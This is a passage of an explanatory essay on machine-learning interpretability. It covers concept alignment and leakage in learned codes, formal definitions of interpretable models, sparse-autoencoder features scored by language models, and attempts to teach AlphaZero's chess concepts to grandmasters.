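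H can also differ from G. A colour-blind person cannot distinguish certain wavelengths of light, even though those wavelengths helped to produce the image. The biological processes that ripen an apple affect how it looks, but most people know nothing about them and judge ripeness by how red the apple is. The framework assumes that people understand their own concepts. The question is then whether the names of those concepts keep their meaning when applied to the machine's dimensions, a property called concept alignment.

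### Turning a knob and watching the code

Marconato and colleagues explain concept alignment with an imaginary game called name transfer. A person has a knob for each concept and a display showing the value of each of the machine's dimensions. They turn one knob, which might move a shape to the right, and watch which dimension changes. If they can tell which one changes and how, they can give it the knob's name. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, people did the reverse, using sliders to change the code and watching the picture.

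The formal definition starts with a simple case in which the person understands some of the generative factors and can change each one without affecting the others. Each dimension that is meant to be interpretable must have the form

Mⱼ = μⱼ(G_π(j), Nⱼ).

Here π(j) is the factor that dimension j belongs to, μⱼ is the function that turns this factor into the dimension's value, and Nⱼ is independent noise. Every factor that the person understands must have at least one dimension. There are two further conditions:

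- **D1**: if G_π(j) stays fixed, Mⱼ does not change, even when someone forcibly changes all the other factors.
- **D2**: the average value of Mⱼ over the noise always rises as G_π(j) rises, or always falls.

D1 prevents a dimension from mixing two factors, which would leave the person unsure which one it represents. D2 is meant to make the response easy to follow. A code that reorders the person's concepts or measures them in other units meets both conditions.

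Marconato and colleagues prove that D1 is equivalent to disentanglement as measured by Suter and colleagues. Both require that, once factor π(j) is fixed, changing the other factors does not affect dimension j. Strictly, the equivalence applies only to the requirement that no dimension mix factors. A code that stored a shape's horizontal position h twice, as h and 2h, would be disentangled but would have no dimension for the shape's vertical position.

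Code C, which shuffles intervals of h and keeps v, meets D1 because neither number mixes the two positions. It fails D2 because the first number rises and then falls as h increases. The number rises from −2.5 at h = 0.5 to 2.5 at h = 1.5, but at h = 2.5 it must be below 2, because the shuffle has already used the interval from 2 to 3. This example proves that a disentangled code need not have concept alignment.

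Marconato and colleagues note that the same definition works when the person's concepts H replace the generative factors. The result can then vary from person to person. Most people describe a position by left and right, up and down, but someone else might think in diagonals, which code B stores.

| | Reader who thinks in left–right and up–down | Reader who thinks in diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Code A (h and v) | meets D1 and D2 | fails D1 |
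| Code B (the two diagonals) | fails D1 | meets D1 and D2 |
| Code C (shuffled h, and v) | meets D1, fails D2 | fails D1 |

This improves on the disentanglement scores, which rated codes A and C equally and did not account for a second reader. A dimension that stored only the shape's distance from the vertical centre line would also fail D2 for someone who thinks in left and right, because that distance falls and then rises as the shape crosses the image. It would pass for someone whose concept was "off-centre".

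But D2 is only a rough proxy for "easy to follow". Marconato and colleagues say that it errs on the side of caution and that researchers can tighten it for a particular application. Unless they do, some very unhelpful codes satisfy it. The function h¹⁰¹ always increases with h, but it hardly changes between −0.9 and 0.9, then rises from about 0.00002 to about 15,000 as the shape value h increases from 0.9 to 1.1. A dimension that stores an angle from 0 to 360 degrees also satisfies D2 for the factor "angle". In Ross and colleagues' guessing task, people's answers about rotation were close to chance.

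### Blocks of concepts

D1 can also be too strict. Most people could learn to use code B, although each of its numbers mixes two positions. Marconato and colleagues therefore extend the definition to groups of variables. They divide the person's concepts and the machine's dimensions into groups. Each group of dimensions may depend on only one group of concepts, but variables can mix within a group.

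This also covers concepts that have no natural order. D2 makes little sense for the kind of shape, because a heart is neither more nor less than a square. A machine can store the kind of shape as three numbers, (1, 0, 0) for a square, (0, 1, 0) for an ellipse and (0, 0, 1) for a heart, and a person can give the three numbers a single name.

Within a block, D2 now requires the map from concepts to dimensions to be invertible on average and "simulatable", meaning that the person can anticipate what a change will do. For continuous variables, the map and its inverse must also be smooth. If horizontal and vertical position form one block, code B satisfies the mathematical part of this condition, because it only rotates the axes and flips one. Code C still fails because its first number jumps.

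Determining which maps a person can simulate is much harder. Marconato and colleagues say that the variables in a block should be "semantically compatible", so "nose shape" and "sky colour" should not share one. They count a rotation of the coordinates as compatible. They also say that polar coordinates, which give a shape's distance and direction from the centre, are a mixture that need not harm interpretability. But they say that some maps may be too hard to simulate, such as a conformal map, which preserves the angles at which lines cross.

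These examples are closely related, because polar coordinates become a conformal map if one replaces the distance with its natural logarithm and measures the direction in radians. For a shape at h = 1.1 and v = 0.5, the distance is 1.21 and its logarithm is 0.19, while the direction is 0.43 radians in both codes. An engineer who uses logarithms every day might find the two codes equally easy, while many other people would understand only the version with the distance. Knowing the type of map is therefore not enough to tell whether somebody can simulate it.

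Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that simulatability depends crucially on the person's cognitive limitations and knowledge, and the preprint adds that researchers can assess it through user studies. Zachary Lipton had left open how much calculation a person could do in a "reasonable" time. The block version of D2 and the mathematics around it leave the same question open.

### Concepts that affect each other

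So far, a person could change one concept without affecting the others. But many concepts are causally related, and part of understanding them is knowing how. Marconato and colleagues use the example of a piece of metal that changes colour as it gets hotter. Nobody would accept a dimension as "temperature" if heating the metal changed that dimension but not the one for colour.

Suppose a code stores the temperature of a piece of metal in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, along with its colour. Heating the metal from 20 to 600 degrees Celsius changes the Fahrenheit number from 68 to 1,112, and the colour number changes as the metal begins to glow. Painting the metal changes only the colour number. Marconato and colleagues show that a code with block-wise concept alignment reproduces such effects automatically, because the changes happen in the world and the code records them.

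The result does not cover someone who edits the code directly. A machine might have correctly named dimensions for temperature and colour but no link between them. If a person raised the temperature value, the colour value would stay the same, although they would expect it to change. To exclude this, the machine's causal model has to match the person's, so that changing a concept and translating the result into the code gives the same outcome as translating the change and making it in the code. Researchers call this consistency a causal abstraction. It matters in practice for concept bottleneck models, which let users correct values by hand.

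### Zero leakage on one task

Marconato and colleagues also use their framework to define leakage as a quantity. Let M be the dimensions for the named concepts, let R be the factors that those dimensions should not contain, and let Y be a label that depends only on R. Leakage, Λ, measures how much M helps to predict Y:

Λ = (average log-likelihood of the best predictor that uses M) − (average log-likelihood of the best predictor that uses no input).

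In the example where cats get 0.95 and dogs get 0.99, leakage is 1 bit, using base-2 logarithms. Without the concepts, the best predictor can only give each animal a probability of one half, so its average log-likelihood is −1. The concepts let it identify every animal correctly and with certainty, which raises the average to 0.

They prove that leakage, Λ, lies between two amounts of mutual information, I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(R; Y). If M contains no information about R, it cannot help predict a label that depends only on R, so leakage is zero. Concept alignment therefore prevents leakage, since an aligned dimension contains information only about its own concept.

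The converse does not hold, although Marconato and colleagues claim in the preprint that it does. The label Y depends only on R, so by the data-processing inequality M cannot reveal more about the label than about R, and I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; R). Marconato and colleagues cite the data-processing inequality but state it in reverse, as I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; R). They repeat the error in the journal version and conclude from it that leakage can be zero only if the concepts contain no information about R.

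The dSprites experiment provides a counterexample if horizontal position h and vertical position v are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. The label is whether the shape is closer to the top-right or the bottom-left corner, which depends on the sign of h + v. Suppose the size dimension is very slightly higher whenever the shape is closer to the bottom-right corner than to the top-left, that is, whenever h − v is positive. Since h + v and h − v are independent under these assumptions, the size dimension is useless for predicting the label, and leakage is zero. But it still contains 1 bit of information about position, because it can always be used to tell which of those other two corners is closer.

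A test on one label can therefore reveal a leak but cannot show that a concept is free of leaks. For stronger evidence, an experimenter could try to predict position from the concepts, so that any information about position would count as a leak. This test would still only rule out leaks from factors that someone has thought to measure.

*GlanceNets*, a concept bottleneck model published by Marconato, Passerini and Teso in 2022, deals with unfamiliar images more directly. It combines a variational autoencoder with some concept labels, and it makes no prediction when an image seems to contain something absent from its training data. Marconato and colleagues knew of no other concept bottleneck model that explicitly optimised for concept alignment. One shortcoming they point out is that their model aims to match the generative factors rather than a particular person's concepts.

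### How much of the reader the definition includes

Of the five kinds of human factor, Marconato and colleagues capture vocabulary best, since H is the reader's own set of concepts. They also partly account for purpose. If a model only explains whether apples are ripe, concept alignment has to hold only for the concepts in those explanations, and perhaps only for the values that occur, such as red.

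The definition accounts for mental capacity only by requiring simple responses. It does not limit the number of dimensions, so a code with 200 correctly named dimensions passes, and so does one that stores each concept several times. The argument for causally related concepts also assumes that not too many factors change at once. Marconato and colleagues deliberately leave out presentation, even though they consider it about as important as content. They accept that a person may misread a well-aligned explanation through inattention, confusion or too much information. The definition also does not account for what a reader expects to find, although expectations can affect which name a person tries first.

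Researchers would have to measure H before using it, which means getting labels from the person. Crowd workers cannot supply a specialist's concepts. Marconato and colleagues suggest training on general labels first and then adjusting the model with a few labels from the intended reader, or asking that reader only about the concepts that match worst. They leave open how to find those concepts without a full set of labels.

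A concept-aligned code would let explainers, methods that look for concepts inside a model after training, do this labelling with far fewer examples. Without alignment, working out how a model's dimensions correspond to ℓ yes-or-no concepts might take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples, or about a million for 20 concepts. With alignment, changing each concept once is enough, so the number of examples grows only in proportion to ℓ. Even then, an explainer could extract concepts that the reader understands perfectly but the model does not use.

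Marconato and colleagues suggest scoring concept alignment by measuring D1 and D2 separately. They would measure D1 with an existing disentanglement score. For D2, they would change a factor by various amounts and use a rank correlation to check whether larger changes in the factor go with larger changes in the code. This test is stricter than D2 itself. If a dimension stores h³, moving h from 0 to 1.1 changes it by about 1.3, while the smaller move from 2 to 3 changes it by 19, so the correlation is imperfect even though h³ always rises with h. The test would rightly penalise h¹⁰¹ too, so it may be a better guide than D2 to what people find easy. Marconato and colleagues analysed no new data, so they did not find out whether people can transfer names more easily when the score is high.

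### Interpretability as agreement with a user

Later definitions include the user's reasoning as well as their vocabulary. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, complain that existing definitions do not tell anyone how to build an interpretable model. They represent the model by a function m, the user by a function h, and the way to express the model's variables in the user's terms by a translation τ. The model is interpretable for that user if, for every input x,

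τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)).

In other words, translating the model's answer gives the same result as translating the input and letting the user work out the answer. One of their examples uses pictures of the digits zero and one, which may be red. For a zero that is not red, the model receives (0, 0) and outputs 1, which translates to "even". The user sees the translated input, "not one, not red", and also concludes that the digit is even.

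If the two routes agree for only some inputs, the model is partially interpretable. Interpretability therefore depends on the user and comes in degrees, as it did for Miller. Barbiero and colleagues list Miller among researchers who call a method interpretable when a user can "correctly and efficiently predict" its results. But the definition Miller adopted, unlike the 2025 definition, requires the user to understand the cause of a decision.

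The formal version also drops the word "efficiently". The equation requires h to give the right answer but does not limit how long the user takes or how complicated the translation is. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable translation and user. Code C is an example, since a translation can include the list of shuffled intervals. They add that not every user will easily understand every interpretable function. For someone trying to read a representation, how easily they can understand it matters more than whether it is interpretable in principle. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher's definition had the same weakness.

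Checking the equation for every input is usually impossible. An image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. Barbiero and colleagues wrongly say that 2¹⁰⁰ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰.

They solve this by requiring a small set of concepts that contains everything in the input that matters for the answer. Ten yes-or-no concepts give only 1,024 combinations to check. They also recommend building the final step from simple parts that each use only a few concepts. This makes checking feasible for a computer and probably helps people too. But the theorem is about the number of steps in a check, and a rule that a computer can check in 1,024 steps may still be hard for people to follow.

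Agreement about answers can also hide a disagreement about names. In an example from Barbiero and colleagues, a model's concepts have Latin names, and a translation that turns *nulla* ("none") into "one" and *unum* ("one") into "zero" still gives the right answer about whether each digit is even. Checking the model's answers would never reveal that its names have the wrong meanings. Someone has to compare the concepts with labelled examples and correct the names, as in Marconato and colleagues' game.

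*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) replaces the user's function with a "mental model". A person can predict a machine's results if they can build a mental model whose predictions match the machine's translated outputs. This is a better description of what people do, but only an experiment can establish which mental models a given person can build.

### A user with limits

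*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) puts such limits into the definition. Its "bounded formal user" has a fixed vocabulary, a way to decide how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. For example, the user might judge an object to be 0.9 round and 0.3 small, and multiply these to get 0.27 for "small and round".

A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three requirements. It must use each word with the user's meaning. Its output must depend only on the concepts, so changing the background of a picture of an apple should not change the answer. It must also combine concepts only in ways the user can reason about, which excludes a rule with a thousand conditions.

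The requirement about meaning is similar to D2 but slightly stricter. If a change to an object makes the user judge it to be larger, the model's value for "size" must also rise, whereas D2 would allow a dimension that falls as size increases. The value can again rise by any amount, so a dimension that behaves like h¹⁰¹ passes. Requiring the output to depend only on the concepts could also exclude the leak about cats and dogs, if the user decides whether the concepts have stayed the same. The model would then have to give the same answer for a cat and a dog that have the same fur and both have a tail.

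Barbiero and colleagues use these requirements to derive constraints that designers can add to a model's training or build into its structure. They report language models that satisfy the constraints and perform as well as equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from how people design models. This is evidence that the constraints need not reduce performance, but whether a particular person can understand such a model depends on how well the bounded formal user describes that person.

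The 2026 theory starts by describing what counts as interpretable for the intended user, rather than for users in general. That user may be an expert, a group of people or another AI system. Different descriptions lead to different theories, and Barbiero and colleagues compare this to changing Euclid's postulates to get different geometries. The comparison helps separate the mathematics from the facts about readers. A mathematician can work out what follows if a user can handle rules with at most five conditions, but only tests with nurses could show whether five is the right number for a nurse at the end of a shift.

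Researchers can also acknowledge that readers differ and still assume what the reader understands. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) studies models in which some information bypasses the named concepts. It states that which functions count as interpretable is subjective to the user, but then assumes that only the concepts are interpretable, because people supervised them. This assumption makes the trade-off measurable, but it treats a label as proof that the reader understands the dimension. A labelled concept can still leak, and the person who labelled it may not be the one who reads the model.

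## Language models as readers, and concepts people must first learn (2023–2026)

Barbiero and colleagues allow a model's intended user to be another AI system. By 2023, researchers could split a network's internal activity into far more dimensions than people had time to inspect, so they had started using language models as readers.

### More features than anyone can read

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a 512-neuron layer of a small language model. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspected that the network represented more properties than it had neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each property. This can work if only a few properties are present at a time.

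To recover the properties, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the 512 activities as a longer list of numbers called features, most of them zero. Let x be the neurons' activities for one token, which is a word or part of a word. The activity of feature i is

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ),

and the autoencoder reconstructs x as b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ. It learns wᵢ, cᵢ, b and the directions dᵢ, each of which has length 1. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the fᵢ.

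The penalty leads the autoencoder to use one description of the same activity over another. Suppose b is zero and two neurons each have an activity of 1.41. With features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), the autoencoder could use 1.41 of the first and 1.41 of the second, or 2 of the third. The first option totals 2.83 and the other totals 2, so training favours the single feature. The penalty therefore builds in an assumption about the data, much like Thurstone's preference for zeros.

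Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 131,072 features, and larger models have many more. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that one public collection, which covers two of Google's Gemma models, would need tens of millions of descriptions. Spending a minute on each of 10 million features would take one person about 83 years of eight-hour working days.

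### Describe, predict and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had already automated the job for single neurons, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers soon applied the same procedure to features:

1. Find passages in which the feature is very active, and rescale its activity on each token to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Give some of these passages and numbers to a language model, and ask it for a short description of what activates the feature.
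3. Give a language model the description and some new passages without the numbers, and ask it to predict the activity on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activities. This is the simulation score.

A typical version, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), bases the description on five passages that strongly activate the feature, then tests it on five other such passages and five random ones.

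Suppose one of the new passages is "the cow slept beside the tractor". The table shows the feature's actual activity and the predictions a model might make from two descriptions.

| | the | cow | slept | beside | the | tractor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activity | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | |
| Predicted from "farm animals" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Predicted from "things found on a farm" | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.99 |

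To get the first score, we subtract each row's average from its entries, multiply the two rows entry by entry and add up the products, which gives 56.7. The squared deviations add up to 67.3 for the actual activity and 83.3 for the prediction, so the score is 56.7 / √(67.3 × 83.3) = 0.76. "Farm animals" scores fairly well although it misses the tractor completely.

OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of the descriptions, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8, and most of the neurons they described were "not very interesting". GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did.

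Bricken and colleagues got better results with features. They tested each description on 540 tokens, with passages from the whole range of the feature's activity, because the strongest responses alone can mislead. The language model Claude predicted the activity of features significantly better than that of neurons. One team member also rated how interpretable features and neurons were, without knowing which were which. His median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and he considered ratings above 8 quite interpretable. The team said they trusted no measure more than human judgement, but these ratings came from one person who knew the field.

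Later versions of the procedure are cheaper. Paulo and colleagues proposed detection, in which a language model only has to identify which passages activate the feature, and fuzzing, in which it judges whether the marked words in a passage are the ones that activate the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports describing and scoring 540 features for about $50, or 9 cents per feature. Testing the units of a vision network on people would cost about $3.60 per unit, based on Zimmermann and colleagues' estimate.

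*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a form of detection with 14 passages per feature, ten chosen at random and four that activate the feature. If none of the random passages activates it, a model that always answered "no" would be right 71% of the time, so an accuracy of 80% is only about nine percentage points better than that.

### Checks against people

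*C²R* (2026) compared the model's judgements with people's by having three people repeat the procedure on 30 features, making 450 predictions each. Their predictions matched those of GPT-5-mini 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the resulting scores was only 0.74. This can happen if most of the passages are easy, because people and models then agree on nearly all of them and the ranking of features depends on the few hard ones.

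Other comparisons use ratings. *Llama Scope* (2024) had GPT-4o rate each feature from 1 to 5 on how clear a pattern appeared in the 20 passages that activated it most strongly. A manual check also found that about 10% of the features were not interpretable, but it did not distinguish between ratings of 2, 3, 4 and 5. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), the ratings that GPT-4o and people gave to 100 features mostly differed by less than 2 points. But the same paper treats a fall in one method's average from just over 4.0 to about 3.7 as noticeable. Averaging over many features reduces random disagreement, but it wouldn't remove a bias specific to the model's ratings.

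In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two language models rated the features, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.74. This agreement shows the ratings don't depend entirely on the choice of model. It is weak evidence of how people would rate the features, because two models trained on similar text could make the same errors.

A more worrying result comes from *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), which looked only at features with automated scores of at least 0.9. A language model wrote new texts that should have activated each feature. People then rated 62 of the texts that had failed to do so, mixed with other texts and unlabeled. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from texts that activate the feature, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it. Someone who relied on the description would therefore have expected the feature to respond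 to most of these failures. The 62 texts were chosen because they had failed, so these percentages do not show how often features fail.

### High scores that show less than they seem to

Chen (2026) reports in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that Heap and colleagues found automated scores are also high for sparse autoencoders trained on networks with random weights. In a similar earlier test, Bricken and colleagues shuffled their model's weights and found that many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "nature". They could make little sense of the other features. These findings may be compatible, because a feature for one word is very easy to describe and predict. A high score can thus show that a pattern in the text is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing.

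The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features in each of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When they drew a new random set of example passages, lasting differences between features accounted for almost none of the variation in simulation scores in either model. A feature's high score on one draw therefore did not predict its score on the next, though the averages looked steady. Rewording a description had much less effect.

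Across all four scores they tested, such choices accounted for more variation than the autoencoder's design, even though researchers often use the scores to compare designs. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses simulation scores to decide which features are interpretable enough for a detector of AI-written text. If those scores are as unstable as the ones van der Ben and colleagues measured, scoring with a different sample of passages could change which features people see in an explanation.

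Chen's own study measures how well one could do without reading the description. It uses 500 features of a small language model from Neuronpedia, a website that stores features along with their descriptions and scores. The site cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around the point of strongest activity, so that point is nearly always the ninth token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked had an average accuracy of 97.9% on the fuzzing test, while the language models that read the descriptions had 83.8%. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages.

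The website doesn't store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed randomly, the rule would get 88.0% and would no longer be reliably better than the language models. But an even simpler rule, which only counts the marks, gets 96.9% wherever they are.

The same problem affects simulation scores. Suppose every passage has n tokens and only the middle one activates the feature. A rule that always predicts activity on the middle token and nowhere else then scores

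√((1 − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n + κ²)),

where κ is the standard deviation of the middle tokens' activity divided by its mean. With n = 17 and κ = 0.5, the score is 0.89. On the real passages, which are less tidy, the rule averaged 0.73.

The descriptions still carry some information. When Chen cut passages at random points, a commercial model called Jev scored 0.33 with the right descriptions and 0.01 with descriptions of other features. The language models on Neuronpedia also showed no sign of using the position of the marks, although only 16 answers per model could have revealed it. Chen recommends reporting every score next to the best score a rule can get without the description.

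Other researchers have made the test harder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has two language models write descriptions of features and test each other's descriptions. Some of the passages that don't activate the described feature do activate a similar one, so a vague description should do worse on them.

### What a language model leaves out of the reader

Automated scoring still partly tests for vocabulary, because a feature scores well only if ordinary words describe what activates it. But a language model's vocabulary is much larger than any one person's. Some of Bricken and colleagues' features respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The description "base64 text" could score very well and mean nothing to most people. A language model could also follow the Arabic rule in Whitney's hue-shifting videos.

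When a language model is the reader, the score mostly stops reflecting human mental capacity. A description of the shuffled number in code C could list where each interval goes, and a language model that followed the list would predict the number almost perfectly. Code C would then score close to 1, as code A would, even though a person would need much longer to use code C.

Researchers can limit the length of a description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* asks for one sentence and allows at most 120 tokens. Each description is then manageable, but a person who wants to know what the network represents at a given point has to read many of them. The autoencoders that van der Ben and colleagues tested keep about 160 features active per token. At five seconds per description, reading them would take more than 13 minutes for a single token.

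The test also doesn't account for purpose, because it is the same for every feature, whatever people want to know. It usually covers when a feature is active, but someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know what the feature does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found that even the most confident of GPT-4's descriptions of neurons had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a model produce words about reputation, although no simple description covers the text that activates it. They therefore added a score based on how changing the feature affects the model's output.

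Automated scoring can still narrow millions of features down to a few hundred for people to look at. But it can filter out a feature just because language has no word for it. OpenAI acknowledges that a neuron may represent a single concept that people don't understand or have a word for. Any short description of that concept would be poor, so the neuron would get a low score even if a person could learn the concept from examples.

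### Teaching chess concepts to grandmasters

Chess is a good place to look for such concepts, because computers play it better than any human. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) still found many strong correspondences between its representations and human chess concepts.

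The match is incomplete, at least in other chess networks. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts such as control of the centre in a network that plays at grandmaster level. Their detection accuracy was up to 85% in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones, compared with 50% for guessing on a yes-or-no concept.

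Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, aimed to find concepts that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and to teach them to people. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered. They then searched AlphaZero's representation for candidate concepts, which were directions along which positions from the chosen line had higher values than those from the worse lines, and they kept the number of dimensions each direction used as small as possible.

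Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that were new and teachable. They judged a concept new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. To test whether it was teachable, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether this version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. The earlier version stood in for a human pupil, but they later tested people too.

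Their pupils were four grandmasters, all of whom had won world titles. Each player solved puzzles based on several concepts in the first phase, studied AlphaZero's solutions in the second, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts in the third. The table shows how often the players found AlphaZero's answer.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First grandmaster | 0% | 42% |
| Second grandmaster | 33% | 58% |
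| Third grandmaster | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth grandmaster | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean gains of five, three, two and one correct answers. No control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the improvement may have come partly from getting used to an unusual kind of puzzle. The journal version (2025) concludes that machine-guided teaching is possible "at the highest human level". The results support this as a demonstration, but do not give a good estimate of how much people learn.

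It is also unclear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues used puzzles so that nobody had to name or define a concept. A player could have learned AlphaZero's concept, a similar one, or a habit that happens to work in these positions. To find out, an experimenter could show the players pairs of new positions and ask which position in each pair has the higher value along AlphaZero's direction. This would be closer to Whitney's test, in which a person predicts the code from the scene.

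### New words for machine concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and conclude that people will need new words for the machines' concepts. A good new word is general enough for people to use often, but specific enough to tell them something. Chess players similarly coined words such as "fork" and "pin", without which their discussions would be very long.

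A new word can also keep readers from assuming that a model's concept matches their own. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a label such as "sentiment-M", with M for machine, because the model's concept probably differs from the human one. A made-up name might have spared Thurstone his uncertainty about "radicalism", but his readers would have learned nothing from it until they had studied the factor.

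Hewitt and colleagues argue that machines with superhuman abilities are more likely to widen the gap between their concepts and ours than to close it, since by definition they can do things that people do not yet know how to do. This is their reply to the objection that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. Lomasov and colleagues' result is consistent with their argument, but it comes from one network.

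Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe any new concept with a longer phrase. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but ask the reader to imagine describing a house every time instead of saying "house". However, newly defined concepts slowed people down in Lage and colleagues' experiments, so a new word is probably worth learning only if people will use it many times.

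Hewitt and colleagues also tried the idea on a language model. They added new words to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words, using examples of preferred responses. Two of the words taught the model human concepts. One let the researchers control the length of its responses, and the other made the responses more varied. A third word stood for the model's own idea of a good response. People still have to work out what that word means from examples, as the grandmasters did.

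### A vocabulary that can grow

Marconato and colleagues define concept alignment relative to H, the set of concepts that a person already has. Suppose one dimension of a chess program's code stores a concept that no human player knows. That dimension does not meet the definition for a grandmaster now, but it will if she later learns the concept, even if the code hasn't changed. The definition still works, but its result applies to a reader at a particular time.

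We could instead count a dimension as interpretable if the reader could learn its concept. But we would have to decide how much teaching to allow. With no limit, almost any code would count, as it does under Barbiero and colleagues' 2025 definition. A usable definition would have to specify both the reader and the lesson. For example, it might require that a grandmaster can judge new positions correctly 80% of the time after studying 12 solved examples.

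Hewitt and colleagues partly address this with the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that a learner can master some things only with help, and cannot master others even with help. They argue that a new word is useful if the people who will use it can learn its concept. In their view, it therefore made sense for Schut and colleagues to teach champions, who were the most likely to grasp AlphaZero's strategies.

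A concept that only champions can learn is readable only to champions. Schut and colleagues' results do not show whether a club player who studied the same puzzles for a month would learn anything. Whether such a limit matters depends on who needs to understand the system. Four grandmasters may be enough to bring a new idea into chess, because other players can copy their moves. But if a program recommended surgery and four surgeons had learned the concept behind the recommendation, the patient would not understand the reason any better, though she might have more grounds to trust it.
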